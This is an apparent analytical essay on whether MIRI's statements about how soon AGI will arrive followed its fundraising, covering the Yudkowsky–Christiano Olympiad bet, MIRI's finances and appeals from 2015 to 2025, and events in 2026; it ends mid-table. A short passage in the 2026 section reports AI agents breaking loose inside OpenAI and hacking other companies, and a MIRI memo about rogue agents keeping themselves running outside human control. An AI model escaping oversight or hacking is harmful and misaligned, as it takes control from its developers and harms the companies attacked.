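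The date made no difference. OpenAI announced in July 2025 that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, and Google announced its own result two days later. Both systems scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the contest's coordinators graded Google's answers, and that the system worked within the time limit from the same problem statements the students read. A year earlier, Google's systems had taken two to three days to reach silver, and experts had to translate the problems for them.

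OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers and did not take part in the official process. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that results like these depend heavily on the resources and help a system gets, and declined to comment on any whose methods the company had not disclosed in advance. His remarks appear in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a review of the announcements. The coordinators reviewed Google's answers but not its system or methods, so their review didn't fully meet his concern either. Christiano had said he would give companies the benefit of the doubt if they made their attempt within a week of the contest. According to a later comment on his post, the market resolved to yes with his confirmation.

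Yudkowsky therefore won his bit. Neither system solved the sixth and hardest problem. Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving it below 4%, so his more confident forecast also held up. Yudkowsky had not given a probability for that problem.

### What the gold medal revealed about AGI

Christiano had said in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. This doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so he considered a gold about twice as likely if such AI arrives by 2040 as if it doesn't. He also thought a gold would be significant evidence against slow, smooth progress from scaling, and might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden surge in AI's power, from 30% to 50%. But he warned that the forecasts mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that they had little bearing on whether progress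 is continuous in crowded areas of research, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

Three weeks after the contest, the research group Epoch AI argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the medals revealed even less than that. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. The five problems that the systems solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the one they missed was rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal". That May, a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from another competition. The 2025 contest was unusual in having only one hard problem, so it could show only that the systems' ability lay somewhere between medium and brutal. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, because each system had a single chance to submit and made no logical errors in the five proofs.

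A good counterargument is that the winners were language models writing ordinary proofs, whereas Christiano had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would narrowly win gold in an easy year. OpenAI said it had used general-purpose methods and very little training specific to the Olympiad. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* treats this as more important than the medal. Generality does matter more for AGI than a mathematics score, but Yudkowsky's forecast was only about the score.

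The result is very weak evidence about his timeline. He gave a 16% chance that an AI would win a gold by the end of 2025, which is as compatible with a median AGI date of 2030 as with one of 2060. He also had a reason specific to the field, because he thought theorem-proving algorithms looked weak and might improve quickly with more effort. His forecast wasn't especially bold, either. One commenter on Christiano's post guessed that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than 16%, and Christiano admitted that he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian view.

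One bit is also weak evidence about who forecasts better. An observer who began with even odds between the two men would need five such results in a row for Yudkowsky to become 95% confident that he was the better forecaster.

### The bets he didn't make

Christiano wanted many more bets, and during the 2021 exchanges he offered to bet on "literally anything at all". He listed areas where he expected Yudkowsky to do worse, including sudden breaks in measurable trends, where AI profits would come from, and how fast spending on AI would grow. The list also included timelines, since he thought Yudkowsky's were "generally too short".

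Yudkowsky didn't refuse outright, but he asked Christiano to write down his own view of the next five years first, so that Yudkowsky could look for points to disagree with. When a reader suggested betting on something Yudkowsky thought was well over 50% likely, he replied that it would be very hard to find anything in the next five years that he thought 75% likely and Christiano 25%, and that he had few forecasts that confident about anything that wasn't obvious. The two did compare guesses about romantic chatbots and self-driving cars. Yudkowsky's impression was that the chatbots would be earning $1 billion a year before cars could drive themselves everywhere, while Christiano thought self-driving cars would become a large business first.

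One critic shared Christiano's complaint about the lack of short-term predictions and gave Yudkowsky no credit for trying to find a bet. A defender replied that Yudkowsky had offered a fair test, because someone who thinks the future is hard to predict should be willing to bet against a set of confident predictions. The defender seems right. If Christiano had made twenty predictions at 90% each and only fourteen had come true, that would have supported Yudkowsky's view even if he had made no forecasts of his own. But the test would have shown how predictable AI is in the short run, and Yudkowsky could have passed it with almost any median date for AGI.

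*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a May 2022 post criticizing Yudkowsky, says that forecasters who want credit must make their predictions in advance, in unambiguous terms, with numbers, and often enough to rule out luck. The Olympiad forecast meets most of these conditions, although its deadline is disputed. But it was a single forecast, and Yudkowsky stated no probability for his other bets on AI.

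Betting directly on the end point is even harder. In the comments on his 2022 post, Christiano proposed a bet on whether the world economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. He gave this more than a 25% chance. Yudkowsky expected AI to end the world before growth like that could happen. Christiano conceded that the terms were unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky would find it very hard to win before 2045 unless the world ended.

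## Did MIRI stop saying time was short when it stopped fundraising?

MIRI's leaders kept saying that time was short after it stopped holding fundraisers. In December 2020, MIRI announced that it would not hold a fundraiser that winter, and it held no formal one through the end of 2024. By late 2023, its leaders were saying that time was short more plainly than MIRI had in any of its appeals from 2015 to 2019. If MIRI had talked about short timelines to raise money, it should have talked about them less once it stopped asking for money.

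### Why there was no fundraiser in winter 2020

Malo Bourgon, then chief operating officer, announced the decision in a review of the year. In it, MIRI (2020) gave two reasons: its research programme was in transition, and it had already received strong support that year. It said it would make its case to donors when its plans were "more solid".

The plans were uncertain because the research MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", by which Soares meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He had hoped to find new foundations for AI systems that people could align. These would not have relied on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains nearly all modern AI. He wasn't sure whether MIRI had carried out the research badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Some of the staff who had worked on it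 were leaving MIRI, some were trying to rescue the project, and others were moving to new experiments.

A year earlier, in the 2019 appeal, Soares had told donors to expect more exciting results "reasonably soon". MIRI had kept most of this research private, so donors could not have discovered the failure themselves. MIRI could have kept fundraising on the same promise for at least a year or two, but it chose to tell donors about the failure.

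MIRI did not quickly find a replacement. In a discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, an employee said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

Most of MIRI's support in 2020 came from Open Philanthropy, which awarded it a two-year grant of $7,703,750. Together with the rest of an earlier grant, this gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of its expected spending in 2020 and 2021. MIRI (2020) announced the grant in April and said it was in an "unexpectedly good position" to grow.

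Even so, MIRI was not much richer than when it had last asked for donations. According to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, it had net assets of $8.6 million at the end of 2019, about 1.3 times its projected budget for the next year, and it asked donors for $1 million. At the end of 2020, it had $9.6 million, about 1.4 times the middle of its projected range for 2021, and it held no fundraiser. The second year of Open Philanthropy's money made 2021 look safer, but MIRI's finances alone don't explain the decision not to fundraise. The bigger change was that it no longer had a research plan to present to donors.

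### The gifts of 2021

Five months later, in May 2021, MIRI received the money that made fundraising unnecessary. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave it 3,001 MKR, tokens that carry voting rights in a cryptocurrency project called MakerDAO. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829, according to its *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). The same investor had given MIRI $1.01 million in 2017. The terms of the new gift allowed MIRI to spend up to $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. In MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021), the staff compared this to a multi-year grant.

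On 12 May, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave MIRI 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159. The two gifts totaled almost $20 million, about 33 times what the 2019 fundraiser raised.

MIRI was not running a public appeal when either gift arrived. MIRI called Buterin's gift a surprise, and he was giving to many other causes around the same time. A commenter in the forum thread *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M in ETH to GiveWell* listed much larger gifts to an anti-ageing nonprofit and to a Covid relief fund in India.

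The tax filings are consistent with MIRI's figures. MIRI reported $25.8 million in contributions for 2021, and the two gifts plus that year's share of the Open Philanthropy money account for about $24.4 million of that. The table shows how the gifts changed MIRI's finances, using filings collected by ProPublica.

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year's end | Years of spending covered, at that year's rate |
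|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.5 million | $6.1 million | $8.6 million | 1.4 |
| 2020 | $7.6 million | $7.7 million | $9.6 million | 1.2 |
| 2021 | $25.8 million | $6.8 million | $29.6 million | 4.4 |
| 2022 | $1.6 million | $5.3 million | $23.8 million | 4.5 |
| 2023 | $1.2 million | $6.9 million | $19.7 million | 2.9 |

At the end of 2022, MIRI could have operated for more than four years without another donation. The annual limit on the largest gift made little difference, because MIRI was spending more than twice that limit every year and could cover the rest with other money. MIRI (2024) said it had not needed to raise funds "in some time", thanks to the support it received in 2020 and 2021 and its reduced research ambitions.

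### What MIRI and Yudkowsky said about time

In the same December 2020 review in which MIRI announced that there would be no fundraiser, Soares wrote that the whole field was "working under a deadline". He said that he and his colleagues had lost hope in the research partly because they felt they were "moving too slowly", given how hard alignment was and how much time they thought might be left before AGI. He did not say when he thought AGI might arrive.

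This is a lead-time claim like the ones in MIRI's earlier appeals. In 2016, Soares had used the shortage of time to argue for supporting MIRI's research, but now he used it to explain why MIRI should abandon its main project. If a project needs twenty years and the field may have only fifteen, it is better to drop even a sound project and look for something faster.

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky jokingly announced in a LessWrong post that MIRI had adopted a strategy of "Death With Dignity". Most of the post was serious. According to Ladish's summary in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, it mainly claimed that humanity was very likely doomed because alignment was extremely hard and nobody had a workable plan, and that people should still do whatever most improved the odds of survival. Ladish accepted much of this for the sake of argument but found the framing demotivating.

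Neither claim includes a date. Yudkowsky came closest to giving one when he described other people's comforting belief that AGI was thirty years away and that this was plenty of time. He clearly didn't share the comfort, but that could be because he expected AGI sooner or because he thought thirty years was too short. He also wrote that he was now trying a little less hard than when survival seemed about as likely as not, because he no longer thought that hurrying would help much.

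He was more specific in March 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. His *Time* essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023) called for an indefinite halt instead. He noted there that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and wrote that making superhuman AI safe "could very reasonably take at least half that long".

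Half of 60 years is 30, but he didn't say when the 30 years began. If they began in 2023, the work would last until at least 2053, later than the "well before 2050" median he had conceded in his 2021 essay. If they began around 2003, when the institute turned to alignment, it could be finished by 2033. He evidently did not expect the earlier date, since he also wrote that humanity was "not on track to be significantly readier in the foreseeable future". He again gave no date for AGI itself, writing in *Time* that the important thresholds might not be obvious and that "we definitely can't calculate in advance what happens when".

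Yudkowsky signed the article alone, but MIRI soon treated it as its own. He had the text copied to MIRI's blog, partly because readers in some countries had to pay to read it in the magazine. That October, in *Announcing MIRI’s new CEO and leadership team* (2023), MIRI called it "our piece" and gave it as an example of its shift towards public communication. It also made Yudkowsky chair of its board, to reflect how much weight his views already had in its strategy. His statements are therefore harder to separate from MIRI's after 2023 than before.

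The leadership announcement contains almost nothing about how soon AGI will arrive. MIRI called the world's situation "generally very dire" and promised to say more later. Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had not seen many hopeful paths, but that wider awareness of AI had opened new political possibilities.

MIRI's firmest claim of the period came a month later, in the written statement that Bourgon gave to a group of senators on 29 November 2023. He told them it was likely that developers would "soon" be able to build AI that surpassed people at most cognitive tasks. MIRI had avoided such calendar claims in its appeals from 2015 to 2019. He added that the number of years was hard to predict. He came closest to giving a date when he reported that a growing number of researchers thought human-level AI increasingly likely "within the next decade, and potentially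 within a few years". He also made a lead-time claim, that solving alignment might take generations of research but "time seems to be running short".

Bourgon asked the senators for regulation and for government spending on research, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, but not for money for MIRI. By contrast, MIRI had told donors in its December 2015 appeal that smarter-than-human AI might be 50 or more years away.

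### How good a test is the pause?

The best years for testing the suspicion are 2021 and 2022, when MIRI had the most money and the least reason to ask for more. Yudkowsky published both his concession about 2050 and the "Death With Dignity" post in this period. The post would have made a poor appeal, because a charity needs donors to believe that the danger is serious and that their money could help, and he was telling readers that success was almost unattainable. He also considered there whether it would be clever to exaggerate how much hope there was in order to gain resources, and he rejected the idea. This evidence concerns hope rather than dates, but someone who wanted to keep donors would have been more likely to exaggerate hope than to deny it.

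However, MIRI itself was much quieter than Yudkowsky. MIRI says it sent out no newsletter between July 2022 and April 2024, a gap that included the first year of public excitement about ChatGPT. It resumed the newsletter in a year when it was planning a fundraiser. A sceptic could reasonably say that MIRI lost interest in talking to its supporters while it was rich and regained that interest as its reserves ran down.

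There are other explanations for how much MIRI said publicly. It had little progress to report, and by Soares's account its staff were discouraged. In 2023, it also hired Gretta Duleba to lead a communications team, which would be expected to increase its output whatever its finances. But the sceptic's explanation also fits the dates, and people outside MIRI cannot easily rule it out. It is less able to explain what MIRI did say, because Soares in 2020 and Bourgon in 2023 both said publicly, with no fundraiser under way, that time was short.

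MIRI also kept taking money after it suspended its public fundraising campaigns. In its 2020 review, it said donations were still welcome, linked to its donation page and reported a new $563,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Large funders could still read MIRI's strategy posts before deciding on grants, and a few of these funders had become far more important to MIRI than the hundreds of people who gave to its winter drives.

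Urgent language can also help a charity raise money much later by making it better known. A charity that expects to need money in 2025 therefore has a reason to be well known in 2023. A reader discussing *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that Jeff Bezos had just started following Yudkowsky on Twitter, and thought the article might attract the attention of other rich and powerful people who wanted AI to go well. There is no sign that Yudkowsky wrote it for that purpose, and MIRI's contributions in 2023 were its lowest in the table.

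The pause in fundraising also can't show whether MIRI said time was short for the sake of reputation or recruiting, because those motives remain when a fundraiser ends. Yudkowsky's standing depends partly on whether people think AI is an emergency, and MIRI had used its most urgent language of the 2010s to attract engineers.

Another difficulty is that AI was improving quickly throughout. In the newsletter summarizing the December 2020 review, MIRI described DeepMind's AlphaFold as a very large advance in predicting protein shapes. ChatGPT followed two years later, and in its January 2024 strategy update MIRI cited it as one thing that had made policymakers more willing to discuss extinction. One reader of the Yudkowsky article thought he should have stressed that ChatGPT was not the source of his fear, since he had been saying for years that nobody knew when AGI would arrive. The reader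 was right about Yudkowsky, but Bourgon cited recent language models as evidence of rapid progress, and he had good grounds to sound more urgent in 2023 than MIRI had in 2015.

Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the test. Suppose MIRI's urgency had a 50% chance of lasting through the pause without noticeably fading if it was mainly for fundraising, and a 90% chance if it was sincere. It did last, so a reader who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should put the fundraising explanation at 50 ÷ (50 + 90), or about 36%. But if progress in AI would have kept even an insincere MIRI sounding urgent, the 50% might have been 70%. The same reader should then put the fundraising explanation at 70 ÷ (70 + 90), or about 44%, only slightly below the 50% they started with.

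## What have MIRI's appeals since 2024 said about how much time is left?

MIRI held its next public fundraiser in December 2025. From 2015 to 2019 it had mainly asked donors to fund alignment research, but it now planned to warn people about superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every strategically important activity, and to help governments stop companies from building it. MIRI told donors that the next few years might be an especially good time to do this, but did not tell them when it expected AGI. It had already published a rough timeline in other documents.

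### Why MIRI turned from research to warning

In the January 2024 mission update, Bourgon wrote that MIRI thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. He wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had added to MIRI's pessimism. MIRI already expected AGI to arrive soon, but some staff now found it more plausible that developers could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms.

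Politicians and the public had reacted better than MIRI expected. At the Senate forum that Bourgon attended in late 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking everyone for their probability of doom. MIRI therefore made its first objective an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Public communication would support that objective, and MIRI expected research to matter less. Bourgon thought such efforts "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse.

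The change altered what MIRI needed time for. It had once hoped that researchers would solve alignment before anyone built AGI. Under the new plan, governments would hold AGI back until people knew how to build it safely. Soares and Yudkowsky both wanted humanity to enhance its own intelligence first, for example by uploading (running a copy of a person's mind on a computer), and then leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. One reader of the update objected that uploading looked many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI looked only a few years away. If so, a halt would have to last decades. In a 2024 newsletter, MIRI said it hoped governments would stop the most advanced AI development "for a very long time".

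Another reader thought the change would backfire because MIRI would fail in politics and still discourage people from doing technical research. The damage would be greatest if AGI is far away, since the researchers would then have had time to succeed.

In May, Duleba (2024) explained in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* how MIRI meant to persuade governments. She rejected advice from several people that the organization be more diplomatic, partly because she thought that only "the full unvarnished message" would lead governments to take drastic measures. After that, MIRI could not plausibly cite tact as its reason for leaving dates out of its appeals.

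In a September briefing on extinction risk, MIRI (2024) called the timeline to superintelligence "uncertain, but probably not long". The table sorts the main statements about time in these four documents, none of which MIRI wrote mainly to raise money.

| Document | What MIRI said about time | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Mission update, January 2024 | By default, people will "soon" develop AI smarter than themselves | Calendar |
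| Mission update, January 2024 | Alignment researchers are very unlikely to make progress quickly enough | Lead-time |
| Mission update, January 2024 | This may be a critical time for setting precedents in policy | Opportunity |
| Newsletter, 2024 | MIRI is increasingly pessimistic that humanity will solve alignment "in time" | Lead-time |
| Communications strategy, May 2024 | Governments must shut down the most advanced AI projects "before it is too late", and "the clock is ticking" | Calendar or lead-time |
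| Briefing, September 2024 | MIRI would not rule out superintelligence in the next year or two, and would be surprised if it were several decades away | Calendar |

Duleba's ticking clock is the most urgent image in the table but the least informative, because it fits a deadline in either 2027 or 2060. The briefing is much more useful to a donor because it gives both an early and a late limit.

*The Problem*, MIRI's essay setting out the case for extinction risk, gives a slightly tighter version: MIRI would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away. MIRI didn't attach probabilities to these phrases. The next table shows what they could mean if "moderately surprised" stands for a 10%, 20% or 30% chance, and if the chance of such AI arriving is the same every year until it arrives.

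| Chance that it takes more than 20 years | Median | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 years | 21% |
| 20% | 9 years | 15% |
| 30% | 12 years | 11% |

All three rows fit the first half of MIRI's statement too, because few people would be comfortable ruling out something with an 11% chance. The middle row also matches the median of 9 years from MIRI's 2023 poll of its researchers, although the poll used a different definition of AGI. So by its next fundraiser, MIRI had published enough for a careful reader to work out a median of roughly six to twelve years.

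### The fundraiser MIRI put off

MIRI had planned to ask for money sooner. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said it would fundraise later that year for the first time in five years, but at the end of the year it published a short status update instead.

MIRI explained there that it had expected to have less than two years of reserves by then, but it had spent less than planned in 2024 and its stocks and bonds had done well. It now projected that it would have $16 million at the end of the year and spend $6.5–7 million in 2025, which left it with just over two years of reserves. That was more than it had usually had during past fundraisers.

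MIRI told donors that it did not urgently need more funds. In the same update, it wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend the most advanced AI research. It therefore treated the danger and its need for money as separate questions, which a charity trying to profit from fear would not have done.

The update did contain a mild reason to give soon. MIRI didn't know how many of the people who had paid for alignment research would also pay for policy and communications, so it said donations and expressions of interest "may be especially useful over the next few months" as a guide to how fast it could grow. This is a short-lived opportunity claim, because the information would be less useful once MIRI had made its plans.

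One reader complained that the update said almost nothing about what MIRI had done that year. A member of the communications team answered that much of the year had gone into hiring and preparation, and that donors could reasonably wait until MIRI made a proper call for funds the following year. A few months earlier, MIRI had said it could not rule out superintelligence within a year or two.

The advice to wait was still sound. MIRI had two years of spending in the bank, so it would probably not have spent a dollar donated in December 2024 until 2027. A dollar donated in December 2025 would have arrived in time to pay the same bills. If superintelligence had arrived before 2027, neither dollar would have been of use. Waiting could have done harm only if uncertainty about future income had led MIRI to turn down good staff, and MIRI was asking donors to reduce that uncertainty.

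### "An especially important window of opportunity"

MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years throughout December 2025. In the newsletter announcing it, MIRI (2025) told supporters that "the mission is going well". This was much more hopeful than Yudkowsky's 2022 post "Death With Dignity", and MIRI gave reasons for the change. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had become a bestseller that September. MIRI's governance researchers had drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and its staff were spending more and more time with policymakers.

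In the full appeal, MIRI (2025) came closest to a statement about timing when it wrote that "the next few years may be an especially important window of opportunity". MIRI could have meant that public interest in AI might fade or governments might settle on weak laws, or that superintelligence might exist by 2030. It didn't explain which it meant, and the word "may" makes either claim hard to prove wrong.

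The rest of the appeal favours the first reading. MIRI wrote that its conversations with policymakers were more productive than a year earlier, and that several members of Congress had said the book affected their thinking. After the sentence about the window, it noted how much the world had changed in the past few years. Soares had made much the same argument in an appeal ten years earlier, in the summer of 2015. In both appeals, MIRI said that people had just started listening and that the chance might not last.

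MIRI also wrote that AI companies were "explicitly rushing to create superintelligence". This describes what the companies are trying to do, and they could keep trying for a long time without succeeding. To a reader who had seen *The Problem*, it would have sounded like a warning about the next decade, but other readers had to guess how long the companies might take.

The only exact deadline was midnight on 31 December. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to match the first $1.6 million in donations, and MIRI would lose any part of the grant that donors hadn't matched by then.

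Some potential donors may not have seen the new case. A page on the donation site Every.org, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, describes MIRI as doing "foundational mathematical research", which is very different from its current work. The page also mentions the "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1980s, when funding for AI collapsed after researchers failed to keep ambitious promises.

### How MIRI arrived at $6 million

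MIRI based its fundraising target on its budget. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and end the year with $10 million if it raised nothing more. Its middle projection for 2026 spending was $8 million. It wanted at least two years of reserves, or $16 million, so it was $6 million short.

The appeal also had a stretch target of $10 million, which fits the same rule of holding two years of reserves. At the upper end of its projections, MIRI would spend about $10 million a year, so it would need $20 million in reserves, $10 million more than it had.

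The target depended heavily on MIRI's choice to aim for two years of reserves. It had aimed for smaller reserves in earlier fundraisers, and the table applies those older rules to its finances in December 2025.

| Reserve rule | When MIRI used it | Reserves needed at $8 million a year | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2015 | $8 million | None |
| 1.25 years | Lower limit in 2019 | $10 million | None |
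| 1.5 years | 2017 | $12 million | $2 million |
| 2 years | 2024 and 2025 | $16 million | $6 million |

Under its 2015 rule, MIRI would have needed a fundraiser during 2026 rather than that winter, because $10 million would have lasted fifteen months.

MIRI's reserve rule thus came to cover a longer period as its timelines shortened. This looks odd, because one might expect an organization that thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year or two to spend its money while it can.

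The two-year reserve is mostly a matter of ordinary management. MIRI said it let the organization hire staff, start long-term projects and balance fundraising against its other work. MIRI's income had also been very uneven since the large gifts of 2021. A charity with uneven income needs a bigger reserve than one with steady donors, particularly after it has changed its strategy and doesn't know who will fund the new one.

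A long reserve also makes sense given MIRI's own view of the future. In the middle row of the timeline table, AI more capable than any human has a 15% chance of arriving within two years, so MIRI would have an 85% chance of still needing to pay its staff in December 2027. If it spent the $16 million evenly over the two years, the average dollar would have about an 8% chance of being spent too late, and the expected loss from holding the money would be about $1.2 million. That loss seems worth accepting to avoid having to dismiss staff after one poor winter fundraiser.

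MIRI's plan to grow so slowly is harder to explain if the next few years mattered so much. Its middle projection for 2026 spending was only 13% above what it spent in 2025. MIRI said it didn't know whether it would add one or two people to its communications team or many more, and that this depended partly on money. Duleba had also written in 2024 that hiring was hard because MIRI wanted excellent communicators who used only valid arguments and shared its perspective, and few people met all three conditions. A donor who thought the next few years mattered that much could have asked MIRI to relax these conditions, or to hold a smaller reserve and spend the difference.

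### What does "if anyone builds it" need from a timeline?

MIRI centred its 2025 appeal on a passage from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In it, they claim that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superintelligence using anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The claim is conditional, so it could be true whether superintelligence arrives in 2030, in 2130 or never. They added that superintelligence doesn't exist yet and that people can still prevent it.

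In the book's introduction, they also distinguish predicting an event from predicting its date. They treat it as fairly easy to predict that people will eventually build something physically possible, and much harder to predict when. Yudkowsky had made the same distinction in his 2021 essay. In the book's online supplement, on a page titled *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, they wrote that "the time seems ripe for a real discussion" of the danger. They based this opportunity claim on the encouraging reactions they had received from officials and national security professionals.

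MIRI's other strong claims from this period are also conditional. In *The Problem*, MIRI predicted an unprecedented catastrophe if developers build smarter-than-human AI "this decade". Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively in the near term.

A person can believe all of these claims and still have no reason to donate this year. Someone who is sure that superintelligence is two centuries away can agree that building it with 2025 techniques would kill everyone, while expecting those techniques to be long obsolete by then. The book's claim is about "current techniques", so it depends on timing. The longer people take to build superintelligence, the more likely they are to build it differently or understand it better, and the less the claim applies.

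For the claim to justify a donation, a donor must think there is a reasonable chance that developers will build superintelligence while their methods are still much like today's, and that a gift now will do more good than a gift later. A timeline affects both judgments, but a rough one is enough. Suppose a donor is deciding whether to give now or in five years, money is worth nothing once superintelligence has arrived, and the chance of arrival is again the same every year. The table shows how much more good the later gift would have to do, if superintelligence hasn't arrived by then, to make up for the risk of waiting.

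| Median time to superintelligence | Chance that it arrives within five years | Extra good the later gift must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 32% | 47% |
| 50 years | 7% | 7% |
| 150 years | 2% | 2% |

Waiting to donate is a serious gamble if the median is nine years, but it could easily be worthwhile if the median is 50, since five years of watching MIRI's policy work could tell a donor a lot about whether it was worth supporting. MIRI didn't say in the appeal whether the median is nearer to ten years or to a hundred. A donor needs to know that much, though not whether it is eight years or eleven.

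A skeptic can therefore accept the book's title and still object that the case for acting now depends on superintelligence arriving within roughly 5 to 20 years. Many of MIRI's supporters seem to rely on a similar timeline. One reader who welcomed the January 2024 update wrote that human extinction could come within 5 to 20 years and called that an emergency. MIRI's position in *The Problem* is close to this range, and MIRI should have told donors so when it asked them for $6 million.

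The objection overstates what the argument requires, because politics can be slow. Governments opened the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first nuclear weapons. If a treaty on superintelligence took as long from 2025, it would be ready in 2048. A donor who expected superintelligence around 2060 would then have good reason to support the work now.

But a slow treaty would be a serious problem for MIRI, whose own dates for superintelligence are much earlier. If the median is nine years and the chance of arrival is the same every year, there is only about a 17% chance that superintelligence will not have arrived after 23 years. MIRI's plan needs governments to move far faster than they did on nuclear weapons. That requires the public and policymakers to be unusually open to persuasion now, so the argument depends on this "window of opportunity" more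 than the appeal's one hedged sentence about it suggests.

A donor who agreed with MIRI about all this would still have to choose between charities. In the forum discussion of the fundraiser, one commenter listed other organizations working on similar problems and asked why a rational funder should pick MIRI over them. A predicted date for AGI isn't a reason to pick MIRI, since a shorter timeline makes every charity working on the problem more urgent.

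### From the fundraiser to December 2026

The drive fell short of its target, but two large gifts early in 2026 helped to roughly triple MIRI's reserves. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) thanks donors and reports on finances, but doesn't mention when AGI might arrive. MIRI had expected to spend a lot of 2026 raising money. It now described its finances as very strong "for the next few years", and it could operate for more than three years at its projected 2026 budget.

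MIRI used some of its new freedom to talk to the public more often. In June it started AI StopWatch, a daily channel of AI news and commentary that, despite its name, wasn't meant to count down to AGI. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) explains that the channel also covers subjects such as jobs, robots and privacy, in the hope of attracting readers who don't already worry about extinction.

In September, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary with a LessWrong post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They gave away 1,000 copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". To show how much had changed in a year, they described AI agents that had broken loose inside OpenAI in May and hacked other companies in July. Such events show that AI systems can already act against their developers' wishes, but not how long developers will take to build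 a superintelligence.

Soares was much more definite on a podcast that autumn. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that the host, Nicholas Thompson, asked whether he saw a more than 50% chance that humans wouldn't be around in ten years. Soares said he thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than a decade left. Since he thinks extinction would follow superintelligence, his median for superintelligence must be earlier than 2036. In 2015 he had given 5 to 80 years for AI. None of MIRI's fundraising appeals from 2015 to 2025 included an estimate as specific as his new one, which he gave to a general audience when MIRI had plenty of money.

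He also said that he wasn't saving for retirement and hadn't paid into his Google retirement account, a 401(k), for a decade. The missing payments are weak evidence of what he believed in 2016, because he left Google in 2014 and employees normally can't keep paying into a former employer's plan. His decision not to save now is better evidence, and it is consistent with MIRI's two-year reserve. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, with the same risk every year, would put the chance at about 13% within two years and 88% within thirty. That person would still want enough money to pay staff in 2028 but would see much less reason to save for retirement.

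By then, other people were giving dates. On 9 September, AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. He wrote that the people building it believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention, which grew when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Opportunity claims were easier to defend in the autumn of 2026 than a year earlier, and MIRI wrote that the global conversation on AI had begun.

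MIRI's next step was an advertising campaign, with a video for cinemas and plans for outdoor ads in New York. Bourgon said that companies were racing to build superintelligence and that "the public never agreed to the risks". This argument doesn't depend on a timeline, since people can object to a risk imposed on them whether it is five years away or fifty. In *rcc's Shortform* on LessWrong, rcc (2026) criticized the campaign for not defining superintelligence or explaining why it would threaten anyone.

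As of 3 December 2026, none of the six most recent posts on MIRI's website was a fundraising appeal. In the newest, a memo on whether a government or company could unplug a rogue AI agent, MIRI wrote that such agents would probably "soon" be able to keep themselves running outside human control.

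## Did MIRI raise more money when it sounded more urgent?

MIRI raised somewhat more when its appeals sounded more urgent, but cryptocurrency prices, matching offers and a few rich donors explain most of the differences between its fundraisers. MIRI ran seven public fundraisers from 2015 to 2025. The table lists each result with the most urgent wording in the appeal.

| Fundraiser | Target | Raised | Donors | Most urgent wording |
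|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | Five targets, the lowest $250,000 | $631,957 | 263 | "Time is of the essence" |
| Winter 2015 | None in MIRI's report of the result | $351,298 | 175 | Work should begin "today", though AI "may be 50 years or more away" |
| Autumn 2016 | $750,000 | $589,248 | 251 | "Little time to shift research directions" once AGI is in sight |
| December 2017 | $625,000, $850,000 and $1.25 million | $2,504,625 | 358 | A "significant chance" of catastrophe "over the next few decades" |
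| Winter 2018 | $500,000 and $1.2 million | $951,817 | 348 | MIRI wants to become less confused "(quickly!)" |
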